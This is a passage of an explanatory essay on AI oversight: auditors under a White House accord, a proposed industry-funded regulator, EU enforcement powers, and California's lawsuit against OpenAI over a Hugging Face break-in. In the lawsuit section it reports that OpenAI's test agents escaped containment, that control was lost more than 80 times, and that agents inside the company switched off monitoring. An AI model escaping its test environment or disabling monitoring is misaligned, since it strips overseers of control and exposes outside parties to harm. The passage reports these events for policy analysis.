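The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, relies more on auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, though the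 auditors could use the month in between to learn how the companies work.

Another proposal would combine industry's knowledge with the government's power. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund the body, and a federal agency would supervise it. It could probably afford better experts than most government offices, but its independence would depend on whether companies could cut its budget after a verdict they disliked.

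States have mostly written company practice into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice passed. If that practice is as incomplete as Stelling and colleagues found, the laws will be too.

### The European Commission's powers

Europe's arrangement is easier to examine because the law sets out the regulator's powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

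That is enough to make a large company pay attention, and restricting sales could cost it even more. The Commission also has no share in the company's profits. But under the EU's code, each company still defines its own risk tiers and safety margin, so the Commission will often have to judge whether a company chose a reasonable standard as well as whether it met that standard. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Commission can act on a break-in that happens during testing.

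### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts usually judge a method after it has hurt somebody. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it endangers the public, and that its promises about safety were deceptive.

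Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already got out.

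That last allegation may matter most. If staff had clear evidence of earlier escapes, OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody could have predicted another. But if the signs were a few strange lines among millions of records, they may look much clearer now than they did in June. The deception claim doesn't depend on whether OpenAI could have predicted the attack, since a company can mislead people about its safeguards without foreseeing a particular attack.

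OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

The point about other labs is a fair complaint about unequal treatment. But it could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability if the labs had identified the problem before July. A common practice can also be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of their competitors didn't either. That was a negligence case, so it doesn't settle a claim of public nuisance.

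The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information in September. The state says OpenAI responded mainly with public material and redacted messages, but also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI may cooperate more with an investigator it invites, but only an investigator with legal authority can ask a judge to enforce a request.

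The company doesn't always know the most, either. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from disclosing problems. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. Another company might read the complaint and decide to publish less. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring every developer to report such incidents, so that staying silent also carries legal risk.

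The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful before any harm occurs, but only damage it could afford to pay for counts towards its expected loss. Suppose a launch would earn $200 million and has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the launch is a bad idea. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it still has a financial reason to launch. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would remove that reason if the premium reflected the risk, and the insurer would want to inspect the model before the launch.
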